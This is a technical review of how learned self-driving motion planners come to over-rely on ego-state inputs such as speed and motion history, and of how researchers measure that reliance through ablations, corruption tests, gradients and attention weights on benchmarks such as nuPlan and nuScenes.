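# Training Driving Planners Not to Depend on a Few Input Features

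## How a learned planner comes to lean on a few inputs

The motion planner in a self-driving vehicle plans where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds. It takes the perception system's description of the road and of the vehicles and people on it, and sends a planned trajectory to a controller that operates the steering and pedals. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as sets of rules or as cost functions for a search procedure to minimise. A learned planner uses a neural network instead. Engineers usually train it by imitation learning, which means recording human drivers (the "experts") and adjusting the network until its planned trajectories reproduce the recorded ones.

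Some inputs predict the expert driver's next move very well without causing it. The vehicle's own speed is the clearest example, since a car travelling at 10 metres per second will almost certainly be travelling at about the same speed half a second later. A network that relies on such an input can match the recorded driving closely and still drive badly, because once it is in control, the input reflects its own earlier outputs rather than a competent human's. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by removing inputs at random, limiting how much the network concentrates on a few of them, and penalising the information in its internal representation. Others process different inputs in separate network branches or let the planner drive in simulation during training.

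### Inputs, output and loss

Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator from the autonomous-driving company Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planners discussed here use object tracks rather than nuPlan's camera images. An offline perception system produced these tracks using both past and future frames, so the positions of other vehicles are close to exact, and perception errors rarely cause crashes in simulation.

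*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the inputs to PlanTF, the planner whose results matter most below. At each step, PlanTF can draw on the tracks of surrounding objects over the last two seconds, the traffic lights, a detailed map, the speed limits and the route. It can also use the ego state, a set of numbers giving the position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle of the vehicle it drives (the ego vehicle). Each of these numbers is called a channel. PlanTF outputs a trajectory for the next eight seconds.

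Training compares that trajectory with what the human did. Let $x_i$ be the inputs at recorded moment $i$, let $y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,T}$ be the points through which the human then drove, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the network with parameters $\theta$. A common loss is the mean absolute error,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat y_{i,t}-y_{i,t}\right\rVert_1,\qquad \hat y_i=\pi_\theta(x_i).$$

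*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of loss for PDM-Open, a small network that plans from the route's centreline and the ego vehicle's recent motion. With points half a second apart, $T$ is 16. The loss depends only on the trajectories, so two networks that produce the same trajectory have the same loss, even if one brakes because a light is red and the other because the car was already braking.

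### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

A trained planner can be tested in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path regardless of the plan, and the test compares each planned trajectory with the recorded one. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated car, so its errors change its later inputs. A nuPlan closed-loop run lasts 15 seconds at ten steps per second. A controller converts the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model computes the car's resulting position.

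nuPlan has three scores, which Cheng and colleagues give on a scale from 0 to 100. The open-loop score (OLS) measures closeness to the human trajectory. The non-reactive closed-loop score (NR-CLS) lets the planner drive while all other traffic replays its recorded motion. The reactive closed-loop score (R-CLS) is the same calculation with other vehicles under the control of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule that adjusts speed to the gap ahead. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write the score of a single scenario as

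$$\text{score}=\prod_{m\in M}\text{score}_m\times\frac{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w\,\text{score}_w}{\sum_{w\in W}\text{weight}_w},$$

where the metrics in $M$ act as penalties and those in $W$ as an ordinary weighted average.

For the OLS, the average covers errors in position and, with double weight, errors in heading, over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. A scenario scores zero if more than 30 per cent of the plans miss, a miss being a deviation beyond 6, 8 or 16 metres at those horizons. (The supplement scales the error terms linearly; Motional's *nuplan-devkit* documentation describes them as pass or fail at the same limits.)

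The closed-loop penalties are harsher. A scenario scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic, or covers less than a fifth of the distance the human covered. The weighted average then includes time to collision and progress (weight 5 each), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). Running a red light has no penalty of its own, so a planner that runs one loses points only for the consequences, such as a collision with crossing traffic.

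Cheng and colleagues built two test sets from the 14 scenario types of the 2023 nuPlan competition, with 20 scenarios per type. For Test14-random, they chose the scenarios at random. For Test14-hard, they ran 100 scenarios of each type with PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, and kept the 20 on which it did worst. As a baseline, replaying the human driver's trajectory scores 94.03 on Test14-random with non-reactive traffic and 75.86 with reactive traffic. On Test14-hard, it scores 85.96 and 68.80, respectively. The reactive scores are low partly because the simulated traffic behaves differently from the traffic the human was responding to.

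A high OLS is weak evidence of good driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 0.90 open-loop and 0.68 in non-reactive closed loop (on a scale from 0 to 1), while a planner that follows IDM scored 0.30 and 0.73. Learned shortcuts may not be the only cause of such a gap. When Dauner and colleagues cut the acceleration limit of the IDM planner from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its OLS rose from 38 to 48 and its NR-CLS fell from 76 to 66, even though that planner involves no learning. They also note that nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the remaining six seconds count in the OLS but have no direct effect on the driving.

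### Braking for a red light

Suppose a car is 16 metres from the stop line at a red light, moving at 8 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second. The human driver in the recording stops at the line four seconds later. A planner can predict this by finding the light and the line in its inputs and planning a stop there. It can also ignore both and extrapolate the car's current speed and deceleration, which bring it to a stop at the same place and time. Both methods produce the same trajectory and therefore the same loss. Extrapolation is probably also easier to fit, because it needs only two numbers from the ego state, while the proper solution needs the traffic light, the map and the relation between them.

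A human driver starts braking and keeps braking because the light is red. The car's speed and deceleration result from the earlier decision to brake. In the recordings, they correlate so reliably with the driver's next action that a network can use them instead of the light.

Suppose the planner is now driving and brakes slightly too gently, at 1.8 instead of 2. A planner that works from the stop line brakes harder at the next step. The extrapolating planner receives 1.8 as its new input and plans to continue at 1.8, which puts the car almost two metres past the line. It doesn't correct the drift, so the next small error adds to this one. The moments before braking begins are even more dangerous, because the ego state of a car cruising towards the light predicts more cruising. In the recordings, a planner is penalised for that prediction only in the few seconds around the onset of braking,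 which are a small share of all driving. In closed loop, the failure to brake leaves the speed unchanged, which again predicts cruising, and the car goes through the light.

Dauner and colleagues show the same compounding of errors in PDM-Open. In one simulation, the planner's initial prediction follows the human driver's lane, but within half a second it is extrapolating its own errors, and it eventually leaves the road.

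A planner that leans on a few inputs may be doing shortcut learning, which means using a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. The term applies to all kinds of neural networks. For driving, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists three shortcuts from earlier work: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the ego state, and depending on the target point that marks where the planner should head.

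Causal confusion occurs when a model trained to imitate an expert mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, while an identical network with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, and gives "latching problem" as another name for causal confusion.

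The copycat problem is a narrower one, in which an imitator reproduces the expert's previous action instead of predicting the next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), who use the term in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can recover the last action from its inputs. Their example is a car waiting at a light that turns green. If the only actions are brake and throttle, repeating the last action is correct at every step of the recording except one, but a car that follows this policy never starts moving.

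de Haan and colleagues also explain why ordinary validation misses the problem. Write $X^t$ for the inputs and $A^t$ for the expert's action at time $t$. Some components of $X^t$ cause $A^t$; the others are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, influence all the components, and so a nuisance variable can correlate with $A^t$ throughout the recordings, including any that the engineers hold out for validation. When the imitator takes over, its own actions determine $Z^t$ and the correlation may vanish. A robust imitator would have to model $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$, the expert's response if somebody set the inputs by hand. Switch the dashboard light on by hand and the expert's braking does not change.

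They reproduce a driving result from Wang and colleagues that fits this account. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one also received the car's past positions. The network with history did better on held-out recordings, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. It did worse when driving, with a distance figure of 144.92 against 268.95 and an average of 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The distance result is more reliable because the spreads of the two collision figures overlap.

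Wen and colleagues looked for copying more directly in six simulated robot-control tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the expert's behaviour and then on the imitator's. The imitator's actions were more predictable in all six tasks. For the simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 on the expert and 0.018 on the imitator. The imitators that exceeded the expert's predictability by the most also tended to earn the lowest rewards.

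An engineer can cover the dashboard light without depriving the driver of useful information. Speed is a harder problem because it partly determines what a good driver does next, since stopping distance depends on it. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that an imitator deprived of all information about the last action would find it very difficult to predict the next one. Deleting the speed input therefore removes information the planner can use, and it helps to measure how much worse the planner drives without it.

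### PlanTF's comparison of inputs

Cheng and colleagues used nuPlan to measure this dependence. They trained six variants of one transformer-based planner on the same data, changing only the information each receives about the ego vehicle. Two variants receive its past motion, one through the encoder that also processes other road users' histories and the other through a separate encoder. The other four receive only its present state. The first of these gets position and heading, and each of the next three adds one more quantity.

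| Ego inputs | Random: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS | Hard: OLS | NR-CLS | R-CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion history, shared encoder | 90.20 | 56.50 | 56.28 | 88.25 | 48.60 | 51.32 |
| Motion history, separate encoder | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 | 86.77 | 51.98 | 49.34 |
| Position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 | 71.43 | 68.44 | 63.14 |
| + speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 | 82.30 | 68.15 | 62.51 |
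| + acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 | 84.54 | 68.67 | 54.91 |
| + steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 | 85.93 | 65.15 | 55.99 |

On Test14-random, the model with history and a shared encoder has an open-loop score (OLS) 9 points higher than the pose-only model's, but its non-reactive closed-loop score (NR-CLS) is more than 29 points lower. PlanTF expresses the whole scene in coordinates centred on the ego vehicle, so the pose-only model's position and heading inputs do little more than fix the frame of reference. The model has no direct information about the car's speed, which explains its weak OLS. Yet its NR-CLS is within about 8 points of the replayed human's.

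The evidence against the present motion channels is much less clear than the evidence against history. Adding speed lowers NR-CLS on Test14-random by 4.67 points, and adding acceleration and steering recovers 2 of them. On Test14-hard, the pose-only model and the one with speed and acceleration have nearly equal NR-CLS, at 68.44 and 68.67. They differ clearly only with reactive traffic, where they score 63.14 and 54.91. Some of these differences are also small enough to be noise. Cheng and colleagues report the full six-channel model twice in the same paper without mentioning any change of set-up, yet its R-CLS is 77.52 in the first comparison and 74.79 in the second, and on Test14-hard it is 55.99 and then 58.99. They give no error bars, so gaps of 3 points or less in the table are best treated as ties.

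These results also depend on data augmentation. During training, Cheng and colleagues randomly perturb the ego vehicle's current state and re-centre the scene on the perturbed position, so that the network sees examples of recovering from small deviations. The models in the table were trained this way. Without augmentation, the pose-only model's NR-CLS on Test14-random falls to 71.86, while the model with speed and acceleration scores 80.67. A history model scores 65.84, better than either history variant in the table, so the gap between the pose-only and history models shrinks from 29 points to about 6. Augmentation adds 14 points to the pose-only model and almost nothing to the models with richer ego inputs, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to causal confusion. This is plausible, because a planner that extrapolates its own motion has little use for examples of how to return to the lane.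 On these figures, though, leaving out speed and acceleration is a bad idea without augmentation.

The finding on history has independent support. Dauner and colleagues varied the inputs of PDM-Open on a different nuPlan test set of 1,118 scenarios. When the network had only the current ego state, adding two seconds of history lowered its NR-CLS from 50 to 34 but raised its OLS from 69 to 72. When it also had the route's centreline, adding history lowered NR-CLS by 3 points instead of 16. A strong cue about where the road goes seems to make the network rely less on the shortcut. In the same tests, PlanCNN, which receives no ego state, had the best closed-loop scores of the purely learned planners. Dauner and colleagues suggest that the missing input may be the reason, but PlanCNN also differs from the other planners in other ways.

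A later learned planner, Diffusion Planner, has surpassed PlanTF's absolute scores. Look's table of published results lists it at 76.0 on NR-CLS and 69.2 on R-CLS on Test14-hard, both higher than any in PlanTF's comparison. The comparison is still useful because its variants share an architecture and a training set. Cheng and colleagues did not recommend the pose-only model, which they call fundamentally ambiguous. They altered the steering input in a left turn to confirm that the six-channel planner was over-reacting to it. They then kept all six channels but passed them through a state dropout encoder, which randomly hides the motion channels during training.

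### How attention combines the channels

That module relies on attention, as do several other remedies, and the mechanism is simple enough to write out. The task is to merge the channels of the ego state into a single vector that the rest of the network can use. Let $s_i$ be the value of channel $i$, for $i=1,\dots,n$. Each channel has its own linear layer, which turns the number into a vector, the embedding

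$$e_i=w_i s_i+b_i+p_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and $p_i$ is a positional encoding that marks which channel this is. Two learned matrices then turn each embedding into a key $k_i=W_K e_i$ and a value $v_i=W_V e_i$. The query $q$ is a vector of learned parameters, the same in every scene. Its match with each key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the output $h$ is the weighted average of the values:

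$$z_i=\frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_j)},\qquad h=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so when one channel gains weight, the others together lose the same amount. With six channels and equal scores, each weight is about 0.17. If the score for speed exceeds the other five by 3, speed takes 0.80 of the total and the rest get 0.04 each. Because the keys depend on the channel values, the weights change from scene to scene even though the query stays the same. If a channel drops out of the sum, the remaining weights rescale so that they still sum to one. In this example, removing speed leaves the other five channels with 0.20 each.

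An attention weight is a tempting measure of how much the planner depends on a channel, and it is an imperfect one. Differentiating the output with respect to one channel gives

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i\left[W_V w_i+\frac{q^\top W_K w_i}{\sqrt d}\,(v_i-h)\right].$$

The weight multiplies the whole expression, so all else equal, a smaller weight makes the output less sensitive. But training also sets the terms inside the bracket, and a large $w_i$ or $W_V$ can offset a small weight. The layers after $h$ can also amplify a weak signal.

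## How dependence on an input is measured

To show that a training method makes a planner depend less on its speed input, researchers need to measure that dependence. They retrain the planner without the input, remove or corrupt the input to a trained planner, differentiate the planned endpoint with respect to the input, or read the input's attention weight. These methods can give different results for the same planner, mostly because they measure different things.

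### Retraining and removal

Let $S(\theta;s)$ be the score of a planner with parameters $\theta$ when it receives the ego state $s$. Engineers who want to know how much channel $i$ matters can train a second planner without it, which gives parameters $\theta_{-i}$. Or they can keep the first planner and feed it an altered ego state $\tilde s$, in which channel $i$ is missing or false. The two resulting quantities are

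$$U_i=S(\theta;s)-S(\theta_{-i};s_{-i}),\qquad R_i=S(\theta;s)-S(\theta;\tilde s).$$

$U_i$ measures how useful the channel is to a planner that could adapt to its absence, while $R_i$ measures how much one trained planner relies on it. The difference in score with and without an input is called an ablation gap. The evidence for CAR Planner, which limits how concentrated attention can become, includes ablation gaps.

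Suppose a planner receives the vehicle's speed from both the wheels and satellite positioning. A planner retrained without the wheel reading drives just as well, because it can use the satellite reading, so $U_i$ is zero. But the original planner may have learned to use only the wheel reading. In that case it will drive badly when that reading is wrong, and $R_i$ is large.

PlanTF's comparison of inputs was a retraining test, and it showed that an input's usefulness can be negative. Usefulness also depends on how the planner learns. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports NR-CLS with and without the ego state on Val14, another nuPlan test set. Adding the ego state lowered the scores of two networks trained by imitation, from 54.90 to 53.64 for a simple feed-forward network and from 61.25 to 54.76 for a transformer. When the feed-forward network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for driving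 well in simulation, adding the ego state raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. The feed-forward network's 1.26-point drop under imitation is small enough to be noise, but its 11.59-point gain under reinforcement learning is not, which suggests that the harm comes from how imitation-trained planners use the ego state.

An input's measured usefulness also depends on which other inputs the planner has. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's camera input with stored image features from earlier drives at the same place, then fine-tuned the planner for five epochs. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the planner produces one four-second plan per scene and the plan is simulated among replayed traffic. The score fell from 93.7 to 91.1 out of 100. With neither camera images nor stored features, it was 72.9. The live images therefore added about 3 points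 compared with using stored features, but about 21 compared with using neither. The planner with stored features stopped at some red lights it could not see. In most of those cases, the initial ego state already showed the car braking, and the stored features supplied the location of the crossing. The same substitution reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the planner drives in closed loop.

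Removing an input from a trained planner takes less computation, since it needs no new training. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance on an object in the scene as how far the plan moves when that object's entry is replaced with an average or empty one. The choice of replacement matters because the new value can also be a valid reading. Setting the speed to zero, for example, gives the planner the correct reading for a stationary car instead of removing the speed. The test also favours planners trained with input dropout, because their training included missing inputs. An ordinary planner may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar.

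A large effect is not evidence of a shortcut either, since a planner should respond strongly to the car in front. Guo and colleagues therefore combine the size of the effect with a physical check on whether the object could matter, based on its path, time to collision and type. On a benchmark where they had fixed the status of every object in advance, this method detected spurious dependence with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the best alternative that needed no training. Such a check cannot distinguish proper from excessive use of speed, because speed is always physically relevant.

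Dependence is better measured by how far the plan moves than by the plan's distance from the human trajectory, because a planner's reliance can change with little effect on that distance. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects that most influenced SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, the standard open-loop errors changed by less than 0.1 metres.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, in which one input at a time was removed on 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history shifted the plan along the direction of travel about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The cameras' influence relative to motion history was much greater for sideways movement. A single figure for dependence on motion history would have hidden this difference.

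They also checked whether the network had encoded information about a hazard. In simulated scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane, a linear classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's visual features with an area under the curve of 0.998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The network had encoded the obstacle, but the plan responded too weakly to it. In every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model produced plans that ran into it.

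### Blank cameras and false speeds on nuScenes

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the most influential removal test in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. They tested VAD, a planner that maps camera images to a three-second trajectory, in open loop on nuScenes, a widely used dataset of recorded driving. They used the official trained version of VAD that also feeds the ego state directly to the planning module, and changed its inputs only at test time.

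One set of tests corrupted all the camera images with snow, fog, glare or rain, or replaced them with blank images. The other left the images unchanged and multiplied the car's speed input by 0, 0.5 or 1.5, or set it to 100 metres per second. The L2 error in the table is the straight-line distance between the planned and recorded positions. Both the L2 error and the collision rates are averages over horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Curb collisions are plans that cross a road boundary, and the detection score measures how well the model finds surrounding objects.

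| Altered input | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Images: snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 |
| Images: fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.78 | 34.3 |
| Images: glare | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.63 | 41.7 |
| Images: rain | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 | 29.1 |
| Images: blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0.0 |
| Speed × 0 | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |
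| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
| Speed = 100 m/s | 208 | 9.38 | 27.0 | 45.5 |

Blanking every camera added 9 centimetres to the planning error, even though it destroyed object detection. Halving the speed input added 2.8 metres and left detection intact. Setting it to 100 metres per second produced an error of 306 metres after three seconds, about the distance a car would cover at that speed, so the planner was more or less extrapolating from that value. Li and colleagues warn that the collision rate for this test is imprecise, because the planned car may have left the area the model represents. When the speed input was zero, the planned car barely moved, so its curb-collision rate was the lowest in the table.

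The speed results alone would not prove much. Any competent plan has to start from the car's current speed, so a planner given a false speed will plan badly even if it uses every other input well. The stronger evidence is that the same planner barely needed its cameras, partly because about 74 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on only the ego state and the driving command. Its error of 0.35 metres and collision rate of 0.37 per cent were about as good as those of VAD with six cameras, which shows that a planner can ignore the images on this dataset and still score almost as well.

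A further test separates the planner's habits from the dataset. In the supplement to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, the same VAD architecture learns without any ego state. Its error is 1.25 metres with cameras and 4.33 metres with blank images, and its collision rate rises from 1.09 to 7.63 per cent. The network can therefore learn to plan from images, and does so when the ego state is missing. The curb-collision rate stays at 3.8 per cent, but only because the planner without images drives cautiously straight ahead. On turns the rate rises from 9.13 to 17.6 per cent, and on straight roads it falls from 3.05 to 1.69. (The supplement's column headings have these the other way round, but only this reading fits its text and its overall averages.)

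The same experiments show that a planner can rely on an input much more than the input improves its accuracy. Training VAD without any ego state raises the error by 0.88 metres. Setting the speed to zero in the version trained with ego state raises the error by 5.79 metres, more than six times as much.

Later papers reused the speed test with the same four settings. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied it to their planner AdaptiveAD and extended it to NAVSIM and to closed-loop driving in Bench2Drive. *CausalVAD* (2026) applies it to a version of VAD with added modules meant to remove spurious correlations. Numbers from different papers are hard to compare. At 100 metres per second, VAD's error is 208 metres in Li and colleagues' test but 14.9 metres in Tang and colleagues', probably because Tang and colleagues' VAD receives the ego state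 only through the network that processes the images.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses a related test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The models had to classify the car's current and future speed and were given the current speed as a hint. When the researchers replaced a correct hint with a wrong one, the models did worse than a random baseline, and providing five frames instead of one generally did not help. Several frames should show roughly how fast a car is moving, so the models evidently did not check the hint against the images.

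### The gradient of the endpoint

A gradient test asks how far the end of the plan moves when one input changes slightly. For a channel $s_i$ and a planned endpoint $\hat y_T$, it computes

$$g_i=\frac{\partial \hat y_T}{\partial s_i}.$$

In the red-light example, with speed $v=8$ and deceleration $a=2$, the extrapolating planner puts the endpoint at the stop line, $v^2/(2a)=16$ metres ahead. The derivative of this distance is $v/a=4$ with respect to speed and $-v^2/(2a^2)=-8$ with respect to deceleration, so an extra metre per second moves the endpoint by about 4 metres. Both derivatives are zero for the planner that stops because the light is red. The gradient therefore distinguishes the two planners without testing them on an impossible input, such as a speed of 100 metres per second.

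A gradient describes only small changes. If the deceleration reading falls from 2 to 1.8, the gradient predicts an overshoot of 1.6 metres, close to the true 1.8 metres. If the reading falls to zero, the gradient predicts 16 metres, but the extrapolating planner would cruise for all eight seconds of its plan and end 48 metres past the line.

The size of a gradient also depends on units. A change of one metre per second in speed is ordinary, but a change of one radian in steering angle is very large, so a fair comparison multiplies each gradient by the typical variation of its input channel. A low gradient is a good sign only where the scene, rather than the car's current motion, should determine the plan. On an empty road, for example, a planner that correctly holds its speed for eight seconds has an endpoint that moves 8 metres for every extra metre per second. In nuPlan, a gradient at the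 eighth second also measures the sensitivity of a part of the plan that the controller never uses. Cheng and colleagues apply a gradient test to PlanTF.

### Attention weights as evidence

Researchers often present attention weights as evidence of what a planner uses. In one example from CausalVAD, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. The baseline planner's attention map concentrates on the car's own past path, while CausalVAD's concentrates on the other vehicle, and only CausalVAD slows down in time. The paper takes this as a sign of causal confusion in the baseline.

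The attention formula shows why such a map is weak evidence by itself. If channel $i$ drops out and the other weights rescale, the output becomes $h_{-i}$, the weighted average of the remaining values. The change is exactly

$$h-h_{-i}=\alpha_i\,(v_i-h_{-i}).$$

The effect of removing a channel is its weight multiplied by the distance between its value and the average of the other channels' values. Removing a channel with a weight of 0.8 has no effect if its value equals that average.

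How much a value varies between scenes matters as well as its size. Suppose the weights stay fixed, and the value for speed changes by 1 unit between slow and fast driving, while the value for steering changes by 50 units between straight roads and turns. Speed, with a weight of 0.8, then changes the output by 0.8, while steering, with a weight of only 0.04, changes it by 2. If training has set the multiplier $w_i$ for speed to zero, the value for speed is the same vector in every scene, and the planner doesn't respond to speed, however large its weight.

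Information can also bypass the attention module. VAD's image encoder uses the ego state to set up its bird's-eye-view map of the scene before planning begins. Li and colleagues' supplement reports that this makes almost no difference to object detection, with an average precision of 41.6 against 41.3. Yet removing the ego state from the encoder raised VAD's planning error from 0.72 to 1.25 metres, even though the planning module received no ego state in either case. Inspecting the planning module's attention to its ego-state input could not have revealed this route.

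Researchers in language processing have also argued about whether attention weights show which inputs a network depends on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing a word, in tasks such as text classification and question answering. For many inputs, they could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed these weights separately for each input, with the rest of the network fixed, so a trained network might never produce them. They instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the originally learned weights were more useful when transferred to a simpler network. On some datasets, uniform weights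 worked about as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets a poor test of attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply defends attention as one plausible account of a prediction, but it doesn't show that an attention weight measures an input's influence. Jain and Wallace's concern is fairly concrete for the ego state, because channels such as speed and acceleration are correlated. If two channels have nearly the same value vector, the network can shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. A method that limits how concentrated attention is therefore needs a removal test or a gradient test to show that it has changed the planner's behaviour.

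### Absolute and relative degradation

Suppose a researcher corrupts the speed input of two planners and records their errors. The absolute degradation is the corrupted error minus the clean error, and the relative degradation is their ratio. When the clean errors differ, the two measures can rank the planners in opposite orders. CausalVAD's test against VAD-tiny, a smaller version of VAD, is an example:

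| Speed input | VAD-tiny: L2 error (m) | Increase (m) | Ratio | CausalVAD: L2 error (m) | Increase (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.74 | | | 0.54 | | |
| × 0 | 6.94 | 6.20 | 9.4 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 8.9 |
| × 0.5 | 3.80 | 3.06 | 5.1 | 2.84 | 2.30 | 5.3 |
| × 1.5 | 4.08 | 3.34 | 5.5 | 3.26 | 2.72 | 6.0 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 17.57 | 24.7 | 6.01 | 5.47 | 11.1 |

When the speed input is set to zero or 100 metres per second, CausalVAD does better on both measures. When the speed is wrong by half, its error rises by fewer metres but by a larger factor. AdaptiveAD's results are mixed in the same way. The ratio puts accurate planners at a disadvantage, because if a false speed added 3 metres to both planners' errors, the one with the lower clean error would have the higher ratio.

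For measuring reliance, the increase in metres is easier to defend. Let $y$ be the recorded trajectory, $\hat y$ the plan with correct inputs and $\tilde y$ the plan with the false speed. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert\tilde y-\hat y\rVert\;\ge\;\lVert\tilde y-y\rVert-\lVert\hat y-y\rVert,$$

so the absolute increase in error is a lower bound on how far the plan moved. The ratio has no such interpretation. Better still, a paper could report the movement of the plan directly, as Guo and colleagues and Cercola and colleagues do. CausalVAD still plans almost 5 metres away from the human when its speed reads zero, so it relies on speed heavily by any measure.

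A planner can also drive poorly even if its score drops little when its input is degraded. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the positions and sizes of detected objects in nuPlan and ran the planner UrbanDriver with reactive traffic. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The score of a version trained on noisy detections fell only from 0.60 to 0.59, but that version did worse than the original both with and without the noise.

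### What kind of robustness a test covers

Multiplying the speed by 0.5 or 1.5 simulates a faulty motion sensor, though real faults are less regular. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a more realistic version, adding random errors to the position and heading readings of the camera-based planner UniAD while also blurring its images. But a planner can run a red light by extrapolating its cruising speed even when its speed reading is accurate. Resistance to a false speed is therefore only indirect evidence that a planner has stopped misusing correct speeds.

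Closed-loop driving tests that problem more directly, because the planner's own actions determine its later speeds. Reactive traffic also tests whether the planner copes when others respond to it. In nuPlan, only vehicles react, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. Many factors besides the ego state can change R-CLS, so attributing a change to reduced dependence also requires a removal or retraining test.

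Test14-hard and interPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations built on nuPlan, test planners in rare scenarios. *Plan-R1* (2025) lists interPlan scores of 47.72 for PlanTF, 50.07 for Diffusion Planner and 57.74 for PLUTO, another learned planner. The rule-based IDM planner scores 47.07 and PDM-Closed 69.64. Even with its state dropout encoder, PlanTF scores only slightly above IDM, a simple car-following rule. The list has no score for PlanTF without the encoder, so it does not show whether dropout helped.

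Cercola and colleagues built a rare-scenario test that isolates dependence. They added a stationary obstacle to simulated scenes while keeping the car's motion history the same, and 58.1 per cent of the sampled plans ran into it. They then let the model drive in reconstructions of real scenes, with a stationary vehicle initially 40 metres ahead. The model had previously driven 18 of the scenes without a front collision, but now had one in 13 of those 18. Braking was still physically possible, and the researchers had changed only the obstacle. The weakness hardly appears in ordinary recordings because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed.

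An adversary who controls an input is a harder case again. Such an attacker would search for the most damaging change $\delta$ within some limit $\varepsilon$ that avoids detection,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert\pi_\theta(x+\delta)-\pi_\theta(x)\rVert .$$

For small changes, the gradient gives the direction to search in. Li and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and CausalVAD each use false speeds that are fixed in advance and don't vary by scene or planner. A simple plausibility check would reject a speed of 100 metres per second but might miss a well-chosen error of half a metre per second. No one seems to have published an optimised attack on a planner trained with ego-state dropout or a limit on attention. Such an attack would be a demanding test of both methods, because spreading reliance over several channels offers little protection against an attacker who can alter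 speed, acceleration and steering together and keep them consistent.

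## What random removal of inputs does to a model

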